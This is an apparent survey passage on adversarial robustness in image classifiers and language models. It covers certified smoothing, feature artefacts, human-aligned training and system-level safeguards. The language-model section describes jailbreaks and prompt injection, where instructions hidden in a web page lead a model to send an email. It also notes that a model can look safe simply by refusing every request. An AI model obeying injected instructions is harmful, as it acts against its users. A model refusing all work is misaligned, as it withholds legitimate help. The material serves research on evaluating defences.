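Nobody can calculate the vote shares exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture, and each certificate still had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Predicting without a certificate needs far fewer copies, but the system abstains when the vote is close. An attacker who can't change the answer may still be able to make it abstain.

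A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct or rests on legitimate features. A smoothed network that relies on a hospital's metal token to classify X-rays could still receive certificates. A proof can also cover changes that alter the correct label, as in the earlier case of handwritten digits.

### Language models

The budget for images assumes that a very small change to the pixels leaves the content the same. Text has no comparable measure. Changing one letter turns "the drug is now safe" into "the drug is not safe", while a paraphrase can change nearly every word and keep the meaning. A limit on the number of edits would allow the one-letter change but forbid the paraphrase.

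Researchers also test chatbots for failures other than misclassification, often using "jailbreaks", which are inputs that lead a model to produce harmful text despite its safeguards. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the model should not produce such text for any input, so there is no original input that an attack must stay close to. Some threat models also let the attacker retrain the model. The 2026 conference version of their article, subtitled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argues that problems in this field have become harder to define, solve and evaluate than they were for image classifiers.

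Most of the checks above are hard to apply without a perturbation budget. A tester can't increase the budget until accuracy reaches zero, and the link between detection and classification doesn't apply because it relies on halving a distance. Adaptive evaluation is still possible, but gradients are less useful for text because words are discrete. Rando and colleagues cite 2024 research in which people writing attacks by hand outperformed automated methods. A model may therefore pass a test because the testers lacked skill or time.

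Scoring the result is also difficult. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. If a defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, it can get a near-perfect score because both models miss the same harmful answers. Researchers also need to check that the defended model is still useful, since a model could be safe by refusing every request. No measure of this is as simple as clean accuracy, because people use these models for so many tasks. Companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test on the same system.

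Some tasks are easier to score. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page. A tester can check directly whether the model then sent an email it shouldn't have, but the number of possible attacks is still unlimited.

Rando and colleagues also discuss objections to their view. One is that the field has simply moved from toy problems to real ones, which are harder to measure. Another is that newer models are clearly more difficult to attack than older ones. They accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but say that the worst case has barely improved. To make scientific progress, they recommend studying narrower, formally defined problems. One example is a jailbreak limited to a prefix of fixed length, which would again give researchers a fixed attack budget, though a prefix within that budget could still change the prompt's meaning.

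## Research directions that have been proposed

Researchers have proposed several approaches that do not require first separating legitimate features from illegitimate ones. Some would investigate where fragile features come from before deciding what to do with them. Others would train networks to process images more like people do, define robustness more broadly, or protect the system around a model that remains vulnerable.

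### Tracing features to design choices

Buckner proposes classifying non-robust features and recording the conditions that produce each type. Researchers would vary a network's number of layers, activation functions and other settings, and note which features appear. If a type of feature appeared only under one setting, it would probably be an artefact of that setting, and an engineer could avoid it by changing the setting.

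His model is the checkerboard pattern in images from early generative networks. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) identified the pattern's source. These networks usually start with a small, coarse picture and enlarge it in stages. In an operation called deconvolution, each point in the small picture contributes to a square in the larger one. The width of the square is the kernel size, and the distance from one square to the next is the stride.

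With a kernel size of 3 and a stride of 2, the squares overlap unevenly. Along a single row, every second point gets paint from two squares and the points between get it from one. In two dimensions these numbers multiply, so the count of squares covering each point looks like this:

$$\begin{matrix}4&2&4&2\\2&1&2&1\\4&2&4&2\\2&1&2&1\end{matrix}$$

If every square carried the same amount of paint, some points would receive four times as much as others nearby. With a kernel size of 4, four squares cover every point away from the edges, and the pattern disappears. The overlap is uneven whenever the stride does not divide the kernel size.

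Odena and colleagues checked this by replacing deconvolution with an operation that resizes the picture and then applies an ordinary convolution. A network with deconvolution in its last two layers produced checkerboards at two scales. With deconvolution only in the last layer, it produced them at one scale, and with none it produced no checkerboards. The patterns were visible even in untrained networks with random parameters, so deconvolution can evidently produce them before the network has learned anything from data, although Buckner attributes them to an interaction between design choices and the statistics of the data.

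Networks with even overlap often produced checkerboards too, though milder ones, because of the parameters they learned. In some cases, the pattern came from the discriminator, a second network that evaluates the generated images during training, when its first layer had a stride of 2. Changing one setting may therefore make an artefact less common without eliminating it.

Computing the gradient of a convolutional layer involves deconvolution, even though classifiers do not use deconvolution to label an image. Some pixels can therefore have a much larger gradient than their neighbours for no good reason. Odena and colleagues suggest that small changes to those pixels might have unusually large effects and so make adversarial examples worse, though they did not investigate this. Their suggestion is a more specific version of Buckner's guess that classifiers produce artefacts of their own.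 Researchers could test it by training two sets of classifiers that differ only in whether the overlap is even. The guess would gain support if attacks on the uneven networks concentrated on the predicted grid of pixels and attacks on the even ones needed larger perturbations.

Crawford and colleagues found that sharpness-aware minimisation reduces bugs but leaves fragile features as fragile as before. This is the nearest thing to a checkerboard result in classifiers, because it links one type of weakness to one condition, the steepness of the loss. The result for fragile features also held for photographs of house numbers. The smallest perturbation that changed features shared by retrained copies averaged about 5/255 with or without sharpness-aware minimisation, compared with about 11/255 for an adversarially trained network.

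It will be hard to extend this to a full taxonomy, because researchers can't see an inscrutable feature in a classifier, or see when it has gone, as they could with the checkerboards. They would first need a reliable way to recognise the same feature in two different networks. Knowing a feature's origin would also help a scientist more than a security engineer, because an attacker can reverse a fragile pattern whether it came from the network or the data.

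### Trusting what several methods find

Buckner's second strategy, triangulation, comes from sociology, where no single method of investigation is fully trustworthy. Sociologists study the same question using several very different methods and place more trust in an answer that all of them produce. A machine-learning researcher could similarly train many kinds of model on the same data. A feature that appears in all the models is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them.

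The strength of this inference depends on how independent the methods are. Suppose each of three methods has a 10% chance of producing a certain pattern as an artefact. The chance that all three produce it is one in a thousand if they err independently, but one in ten if the error comes from an operation they share. Buckner also recognises that researchers do not know what to vary until they know which settings produce which features. Triangulation therefore needs at least part of the taxonomy first.

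Evidence about transfer shows that agreement between models does not establish that a feature is legitimate. In Crawford and colleagues' test at a perturbation limit of 8/255, a defender who trusted every feature the retrained copies agreed on would have approved the features behind almost every successful attack.

Comparing retrained copies of a network is a weak form of triangulation, and even networks of other designs share many fragile features. Networks that learn without labels share far fewer, though perhaps only because they miss faint patterns. The methods need to differ enough to avoid sharing artefacts, but not so much that they miss real patterns.

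Varying only the model also leaves the data unchecked, because many different designs trained on X-rays from the same two hospitals could learn to use the metal token. To rule that out, researchers would have to vary the hospitals and scanners too.

Agreement between models on a feature suggests that the pattern is really in the data, but it can also mean a risk for the defender, because an attack on a widely shared feature is likely to transfer between models. A feature that only one model uses is harder for an outside attacker to exploit.

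A fair test of triangulation would compare features that predict equally well on the original data, some found by many methods and some by only one. If the features found by many methods more often remained predictive at hospitals that supplied no training images, triangulation would be useful for finding stable patterns. Researchers would need a separate test to show that these features were also safe from attack.

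### Weighing intelligibility against other virtues

People may never understand some features that pass such tests. Buckner's third strategy is to treat intelligibility as one of several virtues of an explanation. Other virtues include precision, factual accuracy, fit with background theory, and insensitivity to background conditions (the explanation still holds when circumstances change). A feature that scores well on these could be worth using even if nobody can understand it.

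Retinal photographs contain a signal for sex that is accurate but unexplained, and whether to use it might depend on the purpose. A researcher looking for new anatomy might pursue it, while a hospital that must explain its decisions to patients might not.

An earlier version of the proposal gave more weight to causal intervention. Buckner suggested there that a pattern is probably more than an artefact if acting on it changes other things in the world. His example of a migraine aura fails this test, since taking medication for the aura does not change the forest. A pattern in a protein chain would pass if a network could use it to work out the concentrations of helper molecules that produce a particular fold. He thought the test might be too strict for some sciences, which accept a measure that gives consistent results across many situations. The published article drops the test but keeps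 the list of virtues.

No experiment has shown that weighing these virtues improves anyone's choices, and Buckner does not say how much of one virtue makes up for a lack of another. Two researchers could agree on every fact about a feature and still reach opposite decisions because they weighted the virtues differently. The proposal would look stronger if researchers fixed the weights in advance, ranked the features in some field, and found that the high-ranking ones held up in later experiments more often than features ranked highly by accuracy alone.

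Buckner's list of virtues does not include resistance to an attacker. Security engineers have to give this resistance more weight than any virtue on the list, although biologists can ignore it.

### Making networks see more as people do

If fragile features are dangerous because people do not share them, an alternative is to train networks to use the features people use. Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, tried this with a training method called the neural harmonizer. It relies on a dataset called ClickMe, in which people marked the parts of an object that matter for recognising it, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels. Leaving out a standard penalty on large weights, the method minimises

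$$L_{\text{label}} + \lambda \sum_i \big\lVert P_i(M) - P_i(H) \big\rVert_2$$

Here L_label is the usual loss for wrong labels, M is a saliency map computed from the network's gradient, H is the human map of the same image, and λ sets the strength of the second term. P_i shrinks both maps to the i-th of several sizes, so the second term compares their broad regions as well as their details. Nearly 200,000 training images had human maps.

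Linsley and colleagues measured perturbation tolerance, the average length of the smallest perturbation their attack found that changed the network's answer, and adversarial alignment, the correlation between the perturbation and the human map. They wanted both to be high, reasoning that an attack that has to visibly alter a monkey's face will also confuse people, or at least attract their attention.

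Among the networks compared, those with higher accuracy on ImageNet tended to have higher tolerance but lower alignment. The most accurate network, at 89.57%, had an alignment of −0.15, so attacks on it tended to avoid the parts people had marked. Harmonized networks had higher alignment than any other network tested. A harmonized version of ResNet50, a standard network design, had a lower tolerance than an adversarially trained version (14.69 compared with 23.95) but was 14% more accurate on ImageNet.

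These results are weaker than they look. The attack took only three steps for each perturbation size, and a longer attack might have found much smaller perturbations, although Linsley and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a very small test with the slower Carlini–Wagner attack. The alignment score also favours their method by construction. Training makes the network's gradient large where people marked the image, and the attack follows the gradient, so the attack's perturbations would tend to land in the marked regions even if the network were no harder to fool.

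In a broader comparison, *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) found that resemblance to human vision does little to predict robustness. They used AutoAttack, with budgets of up to 1/255, to attack 118 networks that already had scores on 106 benchmarks. They then averaged the scores within three groups of benchmarks and measured how much of the variation in robust accuracy each average explained.

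| Benchmarks averaged | What they compare or measure | Most variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Neural | Activity in the network and in the visual cortex of primates | 13% |
| Behavioural | The network's answers and people's answers | 7.1% |
| Engineering | Accuracy on distorted or unfamiliar images | 27% |

The link between behavioural benchmark scores and robust accuracy was statistically significant only at the smallest perturbation budget, 0.25/255. At larger budgets, many of the individual benchmarks correlated negatively with robust accuracy, so networks that answered more like people were often easier to fool.

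Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better than the averages. Two compare networks with the brain's responses to natural textures. Three others use pictures in which shape and texture conflict, and measure how often the network classifies them by shape. Training networks to rely on shape may therefore be more promising than making them resemble people in general. But the study is correlational, and the same correlation would appear if a training method made networks both more robust and more reliant on shape.

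Hoak and colleagues also had to leave out seven networks whose first stage imitates the primary visual cortex, because AutoAttack did not run on them. They attribute this to altered or masked gradients, and suggest that earlier reports may have overstated these networks' robustness.

The largest recent attempt to bring networks closer to people works on their sense of which things are alike. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, started with 4.7 million human answers to a simple task. People saw pictures of three objects and chose the odd one out. The method, AligNet, has four steps:

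1. Take a large image network as the teacher, and adjust its internal representations so that it predicts people's choices. This raised its agreement with people from 44.24% to 61.7%, when the most that disagreement among people allows is about 66.67%.
2. Sort the ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters using the teacher's representations.
3. Assemble ten million sets of three photographs, two from one cluster and one from another, and record how likely the teacher is to pair each two.
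4. Train other networks, the students, to give the same probabilities.

For photographs i, j and k, the probability that a network pairs i with j is

$$\frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}}+e^{S_{ik}}+e^{S_{jk}}}$$

where S is the similarity of two photographs in the network's representation, up to a scaling factor. If the three similarities are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Using probabilities lets the student learn how close the decision was as well as which photograph is the odd one out.

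Before this training, one of the student models represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. Afterwards it placed them nearer to other animals. On a new set of choices that 473 people made between broad categories, the student models' agreement with the majority rose from 36–57% to 66–69%. People agreed with one another 62% of the time.

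The students also became more accurate on BREEDS, a set of benchmarks in which the test images show different subgroups from the training images, such as unfamiliar breeds of dog. Their accuracy rose by up to 9.5 points on ImageNet-A, which consists of unaltered photographs that networks tend to get wrong, though Muttenthaler and colleagues call them adversarial. Neither test involves an attacker who computes a perturbation for the network being tested, so the gains do not show that the students are harder to attack.

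There are reasons to doubt that the aligned networks would be robust. The new training compares networks with people only on natural photographs, so a network could match human judgements perfectly and still change its answer when a photograph is slightly perturbed. *MAME*, which compares networks with human observers, found good agreement on high-level image features but a mismatch in low-level processing, where a faint perturbation has its first effect. Since the aligned models are public, other researchers can attack them directly. Clearly higher robust accuracy than the same networks had before alignment, under an attack adapted to the aligned models, would be good evidence for the approach if the same amount of further training without human judgements gave no such gain.

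### Widening the definition of robustness

Gilmer and Hendrycks called for a wider definition of robustness in a 2019 comment on Ilyas and colleagues' work. The usual definition covers small changes that an attacker tailors to one image. A wider one might also include fog, a new camera, an unfamiliar breed of dog, or a visible sticker. Most failures in ordinary use involve no attacker, and a real attacker has no reason to keep pixel changes within 8/255. Linsley and colleagues widen the definition differently, by considering where an attack has to change the image as well as how much.

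This means a defence has to do more than make a network resist faint perturbations, because such a network could still rely on a metal token and fail at a new hospital. AligNet's benefits, which have so far appeared only on natural images, would also count in its favour.

A good average can hide a bad worst case. Suppose only one of 500 possible stickers makes a network misread a stop sign. If stickers are chosen at random, the network is wrong 0.2% of the time, but an attacker who can try all 500 will choose the one that works and make it wrong every time. This gap seems to matter in practice, since Hoak and colleagues found that accuracy on distorted and unfamiliar images explained at most about a quarter of the variation in robust accuracy. A wider definition therefore has to report attacks separately instead of averaging them with everything else.

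Such a definition would be worth adopting if a set of tests, chosen before several networks were deployed, predicted which of them would fail least often, and did so better than robust accuracy at a single perturbation budget.

### Protecting the system around the model

Another proposal is to stop requiring the model to be robust. Crawford and colleagues cite a 2025 article by Raff, Benaroch and Farris whose title gives its position: *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. A vulnerable classifier causes harm only if somebody attacks it, nothing else catches the error, and the error has serious consequences, so an organisation can reduce the risk by addressing any of these conditions.

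Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications, 20 of which overstate the applicant's salary. An ordinary classifier approves 18 of the false ones. A more robust classifier approves 8, but it misjudges 8% of the honest applicants instead of 5%, or about 29 more people. If the bank keeps the ordinary classifier but asks for payslips before it pays out, and the payslips expose 15 of the 18, it makes 3 bad loans and still misjudges 5% of the honest applicants.

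The payslip helps because it adds information missing from the application. Tramèr's proof that detecting attacks is nearly as hard as classifying them applies to a detector that has only the attacked input, so it does not rule out a check that uses other information. A self-driving car could likewise compare its camera image with a map of known stop signs.

These safeguards also have limits. An applicant who lies about a salary may also forge a payslip, so the bank cannot assume the two checks fail independently. Some decisions leave no time for a second check, and others have no outside record to compare with. Each check by a person costs money, which can cancel the benefit of automation. A safeguard that works now may fail once attackers know about it, as many defences inside the model have.

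The natural test is therefore an adaptive evaluation of the whole system. Testers who know about every safeguard would try to cause real losses, first by attacking an ordinary model protected by the safeguards and then by attacking a robust model without them. If the ordinary model with safeguards led to smaller losses for the same cost, the organisation would have good reason to spend its money on safeguards rather than on making the model robust.

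### Where the proposals conflict

The proposals disagree most over what to do with predictive features that people cannot understand. Buckner would investigate them and might keep them. The neural harmonizer discourages a network from using anything outside the regions people mark. It could not have helped with the signal in retinal photographs that predicts a patient's sex, because nobody knew what to mark. A map of what eye specialists normally look at might even have trained the network to ignore that signal.

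AligNet falls between these positions. It rearranges how a network represents broad categories but penalises large departures from the original parameters, so it may leave many inscrutable features in place. Scientists could then still learn from those features, but attackers could also exploit them. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that human judgements contain flaws and contradictions and may differ between cultures, so perfect agreement with people may not be desirable.

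The proposals also differ on the value of diversity among models. Triangulation looks for features that many models share, whereas a security engineer might prefer to run models that share as little as possible, so that an attack on one is less likely to work on the others.

Whether to keep a fragile feature depends partly on what the system is for. A laboratory predicting how proteins fold faces no attacker, so it can keep the feature for as long as it predicts well. A bank can keep one too, if checking payslips catches most of the fraud. A face recogniser at an unstaffed door faces attackers and has no second check, so training the feature away may be worth the loss of accuracy.
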